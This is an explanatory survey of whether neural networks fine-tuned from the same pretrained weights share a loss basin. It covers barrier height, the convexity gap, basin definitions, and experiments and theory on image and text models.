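# Do models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a loss basin, and what does that show about transfer?

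## What does it mean for two fine-tuned models to share a basin?

Transfer learning is the practice of training a neural network on one task and then adapting it to another. Usually, a developer first pretrains the network on a large general dataset, such as a million labelled photographs or a library of text, and saves the resulting weights as the pretrained checkpoint. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a narrower task, such as recognising disease in chest X-rays, usually with a new output layer. Two fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint produce different models because each run involves randomness. Researchers usually find that these models lie in the same region of low error, called a basin, though some text classifiers are exceptions. Whether models share a basin matters for combining them by averaging their weights, and for understanding what pretraining passes on to them.

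A network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. The networks in this literature have from a few hundred thousand weights to more than a billion. Listed in a fixed order, a network's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss measures how bad the network's answers are on a given set of examples. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability and grows steeply when the network is confidently wrong. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape over weight space, and training as a walk downhill. At each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes which change to the weights would lower the loss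 on that batch, and makes that change.

A training run involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a single number, the seed, fixes all of them. In the text experiments in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), runs on the same task differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and, on two of the three tasks, the starting values of the new output layer.

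Suppose two runs end at weights θ₁ and θ₂. Linear interpolation builds new models between them:

θ(α) = α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂, with α between 0 and 1.

Every weight of the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two fine-tuned models, and α = ½ gives the plain average. The experimenter computes these weights, loads them into the network and measures the loss, without any further training. An in-between model need not work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good settings can produce a useless one. If the loss stays low along the whole line between the two models, they have linear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a low point in the loss that training finds).

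### Why the line must be straight

Almost any two trained networks have some low-loss path between them if the path may bend. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, test error on the straight line between two VGG-16 networks rose to 90%, the same as random guessing. For two other designs, the worst errors on the line were 80% and 66%. They then put a movable point between the two networks and trained it. At each step they picked a random position on the two-segment path through the point and shifted the point to lower the loss there. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the resulting path, which bends only once. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes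 for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, joined many independently trained networks through multi-dimensional volumes of low loss.

A curved path of near-constant loss connects nearly every pair of models, so finding one does not distinguish pairs that share a basin from pairs that don't. Juneja and colleagues easily found such paths even between text classifiers separated by a loss barrier on the straight line between them. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, consider only straight lines to avoid what they call "trivial connectivity results". *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) shows an exception in narrow networks, where the set of zero-loss weights can split into disconnected pieces with a loss barrier between them.

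A low-loss curved path between two models is also weak evidence of where training goes. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) found that the curvature of the loss landscape along such paths rises away from the two ends, even where the loss is flat, so the low-loss region around the path narrows. When they started a model partway along the path and trained it while holding it to the path, the noise in SGD drove it back towards an end, in one case even though the loss rose slightly along the way. The straight line between two models also matters in practice. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Butterfly Effect* that merging two models by averaging their weights gives a model on that line, so only the loss there matters for merging.

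Straight low-loss lines are much rarer. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names two settings in which they commonly occur. In the first, the models share an early part of their training, and models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint are a strong case of this. In the second, the models' neurons are in matching order. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not its function, so two independently trained networks can be far apart merely because their neurons are ordered differently. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes reordering methods that removed the barrier between large image networks, though not between thin ones. Juneja and colleagues ran the same methods on their fine-tuned text models and found the neurons already in matching order, so neuron order is unlikely to explain the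 barriers they saw.

### Barrier height and convexity gap

To put a number on what happens along the line, one needs a baseline. If the two models have losses L(θ₁) and L(θ₂), the natural one is the weighted average of the two, in the same proportions as the weights. The barrier height is the largest rise above it:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂) − ( α·L(θ₁) + (1 − α)·L(θ₂) ) ].

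The bracketed expression is zero at both ends, so the barrier height is never negative. The height is zero when the loss never rises above the straight line between the two end losses.

Some papers subtract the plain mean of the two end values instead. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) does this with the error rate, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) does it with the loss. The two versions agree when the end models are equally good but can differ otherwise. Suppose the end losses are 0.20 and 0.40, and the loss climbs evenly from one to the other. The weighted baseline gives a barrier of 0. Subtracting the plain mean of 0.30 from the highest loss, 0.40, gives a barrier of 0.10, even though the loss never rises above that of the worse end model.

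Barrier height has a blind spot, because it compares everything with the two ends. If the loss first falls as one leaves each end, a ridge can stand in the middle and still be lower than the ends. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, the largest barrier height on any sub-segment of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of BH( γ·θ₁ + (1 − γ)·θ₂, β·θ₁ + (1 − β)·θ₂ ), with γ and β between 0 and 1.

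Take a line on which the loss, at five equally spaced points, is 0.50, 0.30, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.50.

| Position on the line | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rise above the baseline of the whole line (0.50) | 0 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Rise above the baseline of the middle segment (0.30) | | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | |

Over the whole line, the baseline is 0.50 and the loss never exceeds it, so the barrier height is 0. But the segment from ¼ to ¾ starts and ends at a loss of 0.30 and reaches 0.42 in between, a rise of 0.12. No other sub-segment has a larger rise, so the convexity gap is 0.12. From 0 to ¾, for example, the baseline at the midpoint of the line is about 0.37, and the loss there is only 0.05 higher. The usual test counts these two models as linearly connected, even though the loss falls from each model into a separate dip,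 with a ridge between the two dips.

The convexity gap is never smaller than the barrier height, because the whole line counts as one of its sub-segments. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found profiles of this shape when interpolating between independently trained image classifiers after matching the order of their neurons. Accuracy rose slightly near each end before dropping towards the middle. The choice of measure also affected the results of Juneja and colleagues, who grouped their text classifiers by how well lines connected them, then checked whether a model's position in the grouping predicted its score on a test built to catch a word-matching shortcut. The correlation was −0.49 with barrier height. It was considerably stronger with the convexity gap, which also gave sharper groups.

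### Two definitions of a basin

Both measures concern pairs of models, while a basin is a region. Two of the papers above define a basin formally. Both definitions start with a convex set of weights, meaning one that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its members, but they otherwise differ.

Neyshabur and colleagues define an (ε, δ)-basin as a set of points in weight space that meets three conditions. The first is that the loss is nearly constant inside the set: at points drawn uniformly at random, it differs from its mean over the set by at most ε on average. The other two require the loss to be higher beyond the edge. Both use a line that runs from one random point of the set through another until it reaches the edge. In the second condition, a random perturbation of typical length δ, which can point in any direction, is added to the edge point, and the loss there must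 exceed the mean inside by at least 2ε on average. The third condition is the same except that the perturbation continues along the line, out of the set. Thus ε limits how much the loss varies inside the set, and δ sets how far beyond the edge the loss is tested. In practice, they worked along one line at a time, extending it past both fine-tuned models to find the boundary.

Juneja and colleagues leave out the rim. Their ε-convex basin is a convex set in which mixing never costs more than ε. For any points w₁, …, wₖ in the set and any non-negative proportions α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1,

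L(α₁w₁ + … + αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₖL(wₖ).

With ε = 0, this is the ordinary definition of a convex function. A group of trained models forms an ε-convex basin if the inequality holds throughout their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the models. So no two models in such a basin have a convexity gap above ε.

The two definitions disagree on some hypothetical landscapes. An even slope is an ε-convex basin with ε = 0, since a weighted average of models on the slope has exactly the weighted average of their losses. It is not an (ε, δ)-basin, because the loss keeps falling beyond its downhill side. A broad, level floor with one thin, tall spike can still count as an (ε, δ)-basin, since the spike hardly changes the average loss, but it violates Juneja and colleagues' inequality, which must hold at every point. Their definition is suited to testing whether given models belong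 together, but it can't be used to find where a basin ends, since any convex part of an ε-convex basin is also an ε-convex basin.

Models can be well connected in pairs without satisfying either definition. Suppose three models sit at the corners of a triangle, each with loss 0.30, and the loss is 0.30 along all three sides but 0.60 at the centre. Every pair has a barrier height and a convexity gap of zero, but the average of all three models has twice the loss of any of them. Juneja and colleagues mapped the loss on planes through three of their models and found similar rises at the centre, which were smaller when the models were well connected to each other. Kwok and colleagues describe a basin simply as a linearly connected region of low loss, and acknowledge that inferring a shared basin from a zero barrier requires an extra assumption.

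Two models can each share a basin with a third without sharing one with each other. In Garipov and colleagues' path with one bend, the bend point has a straight low-loss line to each end, but the straight line between the ends passes through nearly useless networks. If sharing a basin with the same model always put two models in one basin, nearly all networks would be in the same basin and the term would distinguish nothing. Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* that, after accounting for neuron order, trained networks generally have straight low-loss connections to a central "star" model, whether or not they are connected to each other. For one image network on CIFAR-10, the barrier averaged 0.383 between two ordinary models and 0.078 between an ordinary model and the star.

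The remedy is to test mixtures of many models at once. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) did this for copies of a network trained separately after a shared early stage, and found convex regions of low loss with many dimensions. The largest region, for a small image network called LeNet, was formed by 300 models and had as many dimensions as 300 points can span. This supports the view that those networks share one basin. Most studies of fine-tuning test only pairs, partly because of the computing time involved. Juneja and colleagues needed 114 hours of GPU time to interpolate once between every pair of 100 text classifiers.

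### How the measurement affects the answer

A finding of "no barrier" applies only to the quantity measured, the data used and the points checked. Loss and accuracy can disagree because accuracy depends only on whether the top-scoring answer is right, while loss also depends on how confident the network is. Kiss and colleagues found that the scores of a model a short way along the line were, to a first approximation, a constant multiple of the end model's scores. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes the loss but not the predictions, so loss can rise and fall slightly along a line while accuracy stays the same. Juneja and colleagues also found that interpolated models with lower loss did not consistently have higher accuracy.

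Whether there is a barrier between two models can also depend on whether loss is measured on training or test data. Frankle and colleagues trained a network partway, copied it, finished training the two copies with different data orders, and looked for the earliest split after which the copies were linearly connected. For their smaller networks, that point was the same on training and test data. For ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, it came later on training data than on test data. For Inception-v3, another image classifier, copies split at the 28th pass through the data were connected on test data, but no split they tried produced copies that were connected on training data. Either choice is reasonable. Kwok and colleagues prefer training loss because training moves on that loss surface, while test loss is closer to what a user of the merged model would notice.

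The measured barrier also depends on which points are checked between the two models. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 evenly spaced points, Kiss and colleagues checked 25, and Juneja and colleagues used steps of one tenth. With exact losses, a grid can only understate a barrier, because the true peak may lie between two points. In the widest networks of Kiss and colleagues, the rise in accuracy was about a tenth of the way along, so a grid with steps of one quarter would have missed it.

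Noise, by contrast, tends to inflate both measures, because each reports a maximum and so favors estimates that happen to be too high. The convexity gap is more susceptible because, on a grid of eleven points, it takes the largest of 165 comparisons, while barrier height takes the largest of nine. Juneja and colleagues limited the problem by testing every model on a line with the same 512 examples, so that an unusually hard sample raises all the losses together. When they repeated the work with 256 examples, the correlation with the shortcut test weakened to −0.65, but every model stayed in its group.

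Finally, the definition needs a threshold below which a barrier counts as none. Frankle and colleagues set it at a rise of two percentage points in error, about what earlier work had found along curved paths that researchers already accepted as connected. A stricter threshold would exclude some of the pairs they call connected, so a claim that two models share a basin means little unless it states the threshold used.

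## Do image classifiers fine-tuned from the same weights share a basin?

Image classifiers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually have no loss barrier between them if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is not too high. Much of the evidence goes back to Neyshabur and colleagues, who compared pairs of fine-tuned networks with pairs trained on the same images from random weights.

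### Barriers with and without pretraining

Neyshabur and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They used a version without batch normalization, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals using averages stored during training. Batch normalization complicates interpolation because the experimenter has to correct those averages for every in-between network, as Kwok and colleagues note.

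The four target datasets resemble ImageNet to different degrees. Three are parts of DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in different styles. They contain photographs ("real"), clip art ("clipart"), and sketches by players of an online drawing game ("quickdraw"). The fourth, CheXpert, contains chest X-rays, in which the network must detect five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. Each training set had 50,000 images. On each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned some networks from the ImageNet checkpoint and trained others from random weights. They then measured performance along the line between two fine-tuned networks, and along the line between two networks trained from random weights.

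Between two fine-tuned networks, they found no barrier on any of the four datasets, and some in-between networks did slightly better than both ends. Between two networks trained from scratch, there was a clear barrier every time. Cross-entropy loss gave the same picture as accuracy. (On CheXpert they replaced accuracy with AUC, the probability that a network scores a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one.)

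Both networks in a fine-tuned pair start from identical weights, which gives those pairs an advantage in the comparison. So on the DomainNet sets, the researchers also trained pairs from scratch using the same random starting weights for both networks. This made the barriers slightly smaller, but they remained substantial. A common starting point is therefore not enough to keep two runs connected, and something about the pretrained weights must matter. Neuron order is also unlikely to cause these barriers. When Kwok and colleagues trained copies of a smaller network from one random start, reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers between them.

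On CheXpert, the networks overfitted, and training them past a certain point made their test results worse. The researchers therefore tested both the best and the final weights of each run, and found barriers between the from-scratch networks with either set. They also found a small barrier between the best and final weights of a single from-scratch run, but none between those of a fine-tuning run.

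For the three DomainNet sets, they also estimated the parameters of their (ε, δ)-basin, using the error rate on test images as the loss. Here ε is the variation in error inside the basin, and δ is the distance tested beyond its edge.

| Dataset | ε | δ | Mean test error inside the basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | 0.0038 | 49.14 | 0.2111 |
| clipart | 0.0054 | 98.28 | 0.2152 |
| quickdraw | 0.0034 | 49.14 | 0.3294 |

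On "real", the error along the line differed from its mean of 21.1% by only 0.38 percentage points on average. The δ for clipart is exactly twice each of the other two, which suggests that the researchers tried only a few widely spaced values. For pairs trained from scratch, no reasonable ε would put both networks in one basin.

In the ResNet-50 experiment, extending the line between two fine-tuned networks past each end by its own length showed that the networks lie close to the basin's boundary, with the better-performing region between them. This would explain why some networks along the line between them perform better than both. *Model Stock* (2024) reports a compatible pattern for networks fine-tuned on ImageNet with different seeds. In each layer, their weight vectors had nearly the same length, and the angle between any two was nearly constant, so the networks lie on a thin shell,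 and their average falls inside it. However, each line in the ResNet-50 experiment covers only one direction in a space with more than twenty million dimensions, and the basin could extend much further in other directions.

### Distances between the networks

The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space. Neyshabur and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between all the weights of two networks:

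| Dataset | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from scratch | Fine-tuned network and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| real | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| clipart | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |

Two networks fine-tuned on clipart were 178 apart, slightly more than the 157 between a fine-tuned network and the checkpoint, so they were not near-copies of each other. The distance between them would be 0 if both had moved 157 from the checkpoint in the same direction, and 222 if they had moved at right angles. The two runs therefore moved partly in the same direction.

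CheXpert is the exception. On the DomainNet sets, networks trained from scratch were about four times as far apart as fine-tuned ones, but on CheXpert the distances were 255 for networks trained from scratch and 200 for fine-tuned ones. The from-scratch networks also moved less from their own starting weights on CheXpert. By a separate measure of that movement, they moved three to four times as far as the fine-tuned ones on DomainNet, but slightly less far on CheXpert (4,174 against 4,984).

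Either the nature of X-rays or the training recipe may be responsible. The researchers used batches of 256 images and a constant learning rate for CheXpert, but batches of 32 and a learning rate cut tenfold three times for DomainNet. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

This exception shows that closeness alone does not explain the missing barriers. Two networks trained from scratch on CheXpert had a barrier at a distance of 255, while two fine-tuned networks on quickdraw had none at 219. Such a small difference in distance seems unlikely to explain the contrast, although distances on different tasks are only roughly comparable.

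### Do the networks make the same mistakes?

Neyshabur and colleagues then compared which test images the networks got wrong. On clipart, only one of two fine-tuned networks was right on 1,203 images (619 for one network and 584 for the other). For two networks trained from scratch, the total was 1,631 (787 and 844). The researchers took this as a sign that fine-tuned networks are more alike than networks trained from scratch.

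The clipart numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The from-scratch networks made about 6,200 mistakes each, against 3,800 for the fine-tuned ones, and networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. As a share of each network's mistakes, disagreements were more common in the fine-tuned pair, at about 16% against 13%.

Another way to correct for accuracy is to ask how often two networks would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. With error rates of about 26% for the fine-tuned networks and 42% for the others, the expected disagreement would be 38% and 49% of images. The actual figures were about 8% and 11%, a little over a fifth of the chance level in both cases. So on clipart, fine-tuned networks are hardly more alike in their mistakes than networks trained from scratch, once one allows for their higher accuracy. (The 26% is also higher than the mean error of 21.5%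 inside the clipart basin, so the two measurements probably come from different runs.)

CheXpert offers a fairer comparison because the accuracies of the two kinds of network differed by at most about three percentage points. The fine-tuned pair disagreed 16% to 32% less than the other pair on each of the five conditions. These figures come from one pair of each kind, so it is hard to know how much they would vary with other seeds.

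The networks' internal signals differed more clearly. The researchers compared them using centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same images from 0 to 1. After the first group of layers, two networks fine-tuned on CheXpert scored 0.82, and two trained from scratch scored below 0.01. After the last group, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04. The fine-tuned networks remained alike near the input but diverged towards the output, where the signals are more specific to the task.

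These results all come from one architecture, one pretraining dataset and a handful of runs. The researchers also found that networks fine-tuned on different parts of DomainNet were connected, which makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky pair. But testing only a few pairs can easily miss an occasional split. If one run in ten ended in a separate basin, testing a single pair would miss it about four times in five.

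### Vision transformers and CLIP

Later work tested many more runs, mostly with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. CLIP is pretrained to match images with their captions, and it can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with the class names. The researchers measured the error across the plane through the weights of the original network and two fine-tuned versions. The error contours were basin-shaped, and none of the three networks was at the lowest point. This held on ImageNet and on five test sets of unusual images, such as sketches.

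Wortsman and colleagues went beyond pairs by fine-tuning CLIP 72 times, with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings, and averaging the weights of all 72 networks. The averaged network reached 79.97% accuracy, between the best single network (80.38%) and the second best (79.89%). Its accuracy would have been much lower if error were high in the middle of the group. This tests only one of the possible mixtures, but it is strong evidence that most of the runs surround a common region of low error.

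A selective average, called a "greedy soup", did better still, reaching 81.03%. The researchers ranked the networks by accuracy on held-out images, added them to the average one at a time, and kept each one only if held-out accuracy did not fall.

Kwok and colleagues measured barriers directly, under tighter control. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and fine-tuned pairs of copies on the other dataset. Both copies in a pair saw the same images in the same order, and the only difference was one small change to one copy's weights during fine-tuning. When that change was up to 1% of the size of a freshly initialized network's weights, the barrier in training loss was 0.00 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and at most 0.01 in the other direction. The copies still ended up well apart, at distances of about 38 to 41 and 59 to 71,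 respectively.

Ordinary runs differ at every step, so they should diverge at least as much as these copies did. The near-zero barriers are best read as a lower bound on the barriers between runs with different seeds.

In the most recent test, *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a CLIP vision transformer on one image per class, using plain SGD. The datasets covered satellite images (EuroSAT), pet breeds (Oxford-Pets) and textures (DTD). The two networks in each pair were trained on different images, selected by different seeds. All the pairs tested had a barrier of zero on both the full training data and the test data, and the lowest loss was again at a point between the two networks.

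The networks in these pairs were 1.05 to 1.20 times as far from each other as they were, on average, from the original CLIP. The geometry is similar for the ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on DomainNet, where the ratios are 1.12 to 1.17. However, by the end of training, SGD had changed CLIP's weights by only 0.005% to 0.012% of their overall size. The loss has little room to rise between networks over such a short distance, so the result shows that the runs stayed together, but not that the basin is wide.

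*Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also tested runs on separate data, fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on each half of a dataset of flower photographs. The average of the two networks outperformed both. More than 95% of the weights had the same sign in both networks, so fine-tuning had rarely changed a weight's sign. The paper contrasts this with a clear barrier between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but those differed from the flower networks in architecture and dataset as well as in starting weights. The comparison is therefore weaker than the one by Neyshabur and colleagues, who changed only the starting weights and, on CheXpert, the length of training.

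### Where image models come apart

The clearest exception came when Wortsman and colleagues repeated their CLIP experiment with the same checkpoint and task but ten times the learning rate (0.0003 instead of 0.00003). The error then rose between the two fine-tuned networks in weight space. A shared checkpoint therefore does not guarantee a shared basin, even for a network whose fine-tuned versions otherwise average very well.

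The training method can also affect whether fine-tuned networks can be averaged. The same researchers fine-tuned ViT-G, a very large vision transformer, in many ways, some of which used sharpness-aware minimization. This method looks for flat regions by testing the loss at slightly shifted weights. Networks trained with the same shift on all processors could be included in the average, but adding networks trained with a separate shift on each processor caused a large drop in held-out accuracy.

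Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned four vision transformers, with 86 million to 632 million weights, on CIFAR-100 and found that the barriers differed widely between checkpoints. One checkpoint had been trained further on the standard ImageNet dataset after pretraining on a larger version, and its barriers were about ten times as high as those of a network of the same size without the extra training. The researchers suggest that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable, though one such network is weak evidence for a general rule.

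Medical images may be another exception. *FissionFusion* (2024) reports that averaging fine-tuned networks works less well on medical datasets than on ordinary photographs, and attributes this to an uneven error surface. This is hard to reconcile with the smooth lines on CheXpert, but a poor average is only indirect evidence of a barrier. One badly trained network can spoil an average even when no barrier separates the others, and this is more likely when the networks come from a wide range of training settings.

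Accuracy can hold up along the line between two networks' weights on one kind of image and drop on another. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) followed the line from the original CLIP network to each of nine versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, some lines led to large gains in accuracy and others failed. These lines all start at the original network, so they do not show whether the nine versions share a basin with each other.

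## Why would a shared pretrained start keep training runs connected?

Fine-tuned models may stay connected because they share most of their training, because they end close together with little downward curvature between them, or because a pretrained network responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights. These explanations are compatible. The experiments on shared training provide strong evidence, but they used networks trained from scratch, so they apply to fine-tuning only by analogy. The argument from distance and curvature is a theorem, but its key quantity is hard to know in advance. Near-linearity has the most direct support from fine-tuned models, though the evidence supports only an approximate version of it.

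### Shared early training

Frankle and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights for k steps, then made two copies of each network and continued training each copy with a different data order. They repeated this for different values of k.

When they made the copies at the very start (k = 0), the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network but one. The exception was LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, whose error rose by less than a percentage point. For the other networks, the barrier on test images shrank as k grew and then disappeared:

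| Network | Dataset | Copies connected from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | pass 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | pass 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

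When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 reached the point of stability, they were still closer to their random starting weights than to their final ones. Copies of each network made at that point ended up more than half as far apart as a network moves in a whole training run. Yet copies of ResNet-20 made at step 2,000 were generally connected at every later stage of training, including the end.

Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart. To test whether this explains the falling barriers, the researchers trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps whatever the value of k, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so they depend on the state of the network when the runs separate rather than on how much training remains, at least over training of this length.

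Fine-tuning resembles copying a network very late in training, since the pretrained checkpoint has been through a whole training run before the runs separate. Zhou, Chen and colleagues draw this parallel in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024). *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the copying experiment as the reason averaging fine-tuned models works. But that experiment included no fine-tuned models. Its copies continued with the same task and the same output layer, whereas fine-tuning changes the data and usually adds an output layer with random weights. That layer is at step 0 of its own training, and if each run uses a different seed to set its initial weights, the runs don't share a starting point there.

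Kwok and colleagues also found that more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable for some language models, contrary to what the analogy suggests. Models with a shared start can also lose their connection after enough further training. Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found in *Task Vector Descent* that interpolation between a language model and its fine-tuned versions still worked after long fine-tuning on mathematics problems. But performance dropped severely on interpolation between Qwen2.5 base models and the coding models made from them by training on the scale of pretraining.

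Zhou and colleagues came closer to a direct test by varying the amount of pretraining. They pretrained ResNet-18 networks on some classes of CIFAR-100 for 0 to 20 passes, then fine-tuned them on other classes for 10 passes. For each pair of fine-tuned networks, they compared the internal signals of the weight-averaged network with the average of the two networks' signals. The match improved with more pretraining and depended much less on the length of fine-tuning. In a similar experiment on ImageNet classes, the match also improved when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, but it hardly depended on the similarity between the two fine-tuning datasets. This is evidence from fine-tuned networks that pretraining itself has an effect, although Zhou and colleagues measured internal signals here, not loss barriers.

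### Distance and curvature

The copying experiment shows when runs become stable, but not what changes in the landscape to keep them connected. Calculus gives part of the answer. Let D = ‖a − b‖ be the distance between the weights a and b of two models. If the curvature of the loss along the segment between them (the rate at which its slope changes per unit of distance) is never below −μ, the barrier is at most μD²/8.

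To see why, write g(t) for the loss at the point a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1. Since t covers the whole distance D in one unit, the second derivative g″(t) is D² times the curvature, and so at least −μD². Adding a parabola that bends upward at exactly this rate gives a function that never bends downward:

h(t) = g(t) + ½μD²t², with h″(t) ≥ 0.

A function that never bends downward lies on or below the straight line between its end values, so h(t) ≤ (1 − t)·h(0) + t·h(1). Putting g back in and rearranging gives

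g(t) ≤ (1 − t)·g(0) + t·g(1) + ½μD²·t(1 − t).

The first two terms on the right are the weighted average of the losses at the two endpoints, which is the baseline for barrier height. The loss can therefore exceed the baseline by at most the last term, which is largest at the midpoint, where t(1 − t) = ¼ and the term equals μD²/8.

With μ = 0.02 and a distance of 4, the barrier is at most 0.02 × 16 / 8 = 0.04. Doubling the distance to 8 quadruples the limit to 0.16. The same limit holds for the convexity gap, because every sub-segment is shorter than the whole segment.

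The bound depends only on negative curvature. If the loss curves upward or runs straight along the whole segment, μ can be set to zero and there is no barrier, however steep the sides of the valley. For a barrier of height B, the loss must curve downward somewhere on the segment, with curvature of −8B/D² or lower. The argument therefore doesn't require a "flat" basin. Measuring curvature at the two trained models also helps little, because the loss can curve upward around both and still have a ridge between them.

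With the distances from Neyshabur and colleagues' clipart experiment and the same μ for both pairs, the limit on the barrier is about 21 times as high for the from-scratch pair as for the fine-tuned pair. On the chest X-rays it is only 1.6 times as high, yet only the from-scratch pair had a barrier, so the shape of the loss landscape between the networks probably differed too.

The copying experiment supports the same conclusion. Frankle and colleagues found that the final distance between copies fell steadily as the logarithm of k increased, with no distinct change when the barrier disappeared. Kwok and colleagues also found that distance and barrier height were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general.

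A useful value of μ is hard to get. To guarantee a barrier of at most 0.04 between two networks 178 apart, like the fine-tuned clipart pair, the curvature must never fall below about −0.00001. One can estimate the curvature along a segment from the losses at closely spaced points, but those losses already show the barrier, so a bound computed this way doesn't predict it.

Some recent theory of fine-tuning assumes that models share a basin, so it can't explain why they do. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) proves that the loss of an averaged model cannot exceed the weighted average of the individual models' losses. The proof treats the loss around the fine-tuned models as a quadratic function with no negative curvature. It also assumes a "merge-ready" starting checkpoint, defined as one from which separately fine-tuned models stay in a connected region of low loss.

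Zhou and colleagues derived a similar bound for the network's output instead of its loss. At the midpoint between two fine-tuned models, the output differs from the average of their outputs by at most λD²/8, plus a smaller term that grows with the cube of the distances involved. Here λ limits the size of the output's curvature, upward or downward, near a reference point. They found that the product of curvature and squared distance correlated strongly with the actual difference, which is direct evidence that the two matter together.

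Predicting the damage from merging has proved harder. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) bounds how much higher a merged model's loss on a task can be than that of the model fine-tuned for the task. The main term is the squared distance between the two models, weighted by the curvature in each direction. To test it, Moayedikia fine-tuned BERT, a language model widely used for classifying text, on four tasks and merged pairs of the resulting models by several methods. Across 80 evaluations for each of three seeds, the curvature-weighted measure had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the observed damage, compared with 0.39 for plain squared distance.

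The result may reflect a poor estimate of curvature, which Moayedikia took from the running averages of squared gradients that the training program keeps. The test also concerns a kind of damage that doesn't require a barrier. Merging a model with one fine-tuned for another task can lower its accuracy simply by moving it up the side of its own valley. This requires positive curvature and can happen even in a perfectly convex landscape, which has no barriers. So the result supports distance as a rough guide to merging, but it is weak evidence about why runs on the same task stay connected.

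### Near-linear training

A network that responded linearly to changes in its weights would have no negative curvature to worry about. Near the checkpoint θ₀, one can approximate the network's output f by a straight-line extrapolation:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The output is now a linear function of the weights, though still a complicated function of the image or text, so averaging the weights of two models averages their outputs exactly. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the outputs, so the loss of the averaged outputs is at most the average of the two losses. The same holds for any mixture of any number of models. Every barrier height and convexity gap is therefore zero, and all possible weights form a single ε-convex basin with ε = 0.

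The linear approximation can hold at most within some distance of the checkpoint, and some runs must leave that region. If fine-tuning were exactly linear, no choice of seed or learning rate could produce a barrier. But Wortsman and colleagues found one between CLIP models after raising the learning rate tenfold, and Juneja and colleagues found barriers between text classifiers trained with the same settings.

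Direct tests also show that fine-tuning is not exactly linear. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) evaluated the weights of ordinary fine-tuned models in the linear approximation of the network. Accuracy fell, so the models' performance had depended on the part of the network's response that the approximation leaves out. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a substantial linearization error after standard fine-tuning, which a special training method brought near zero.

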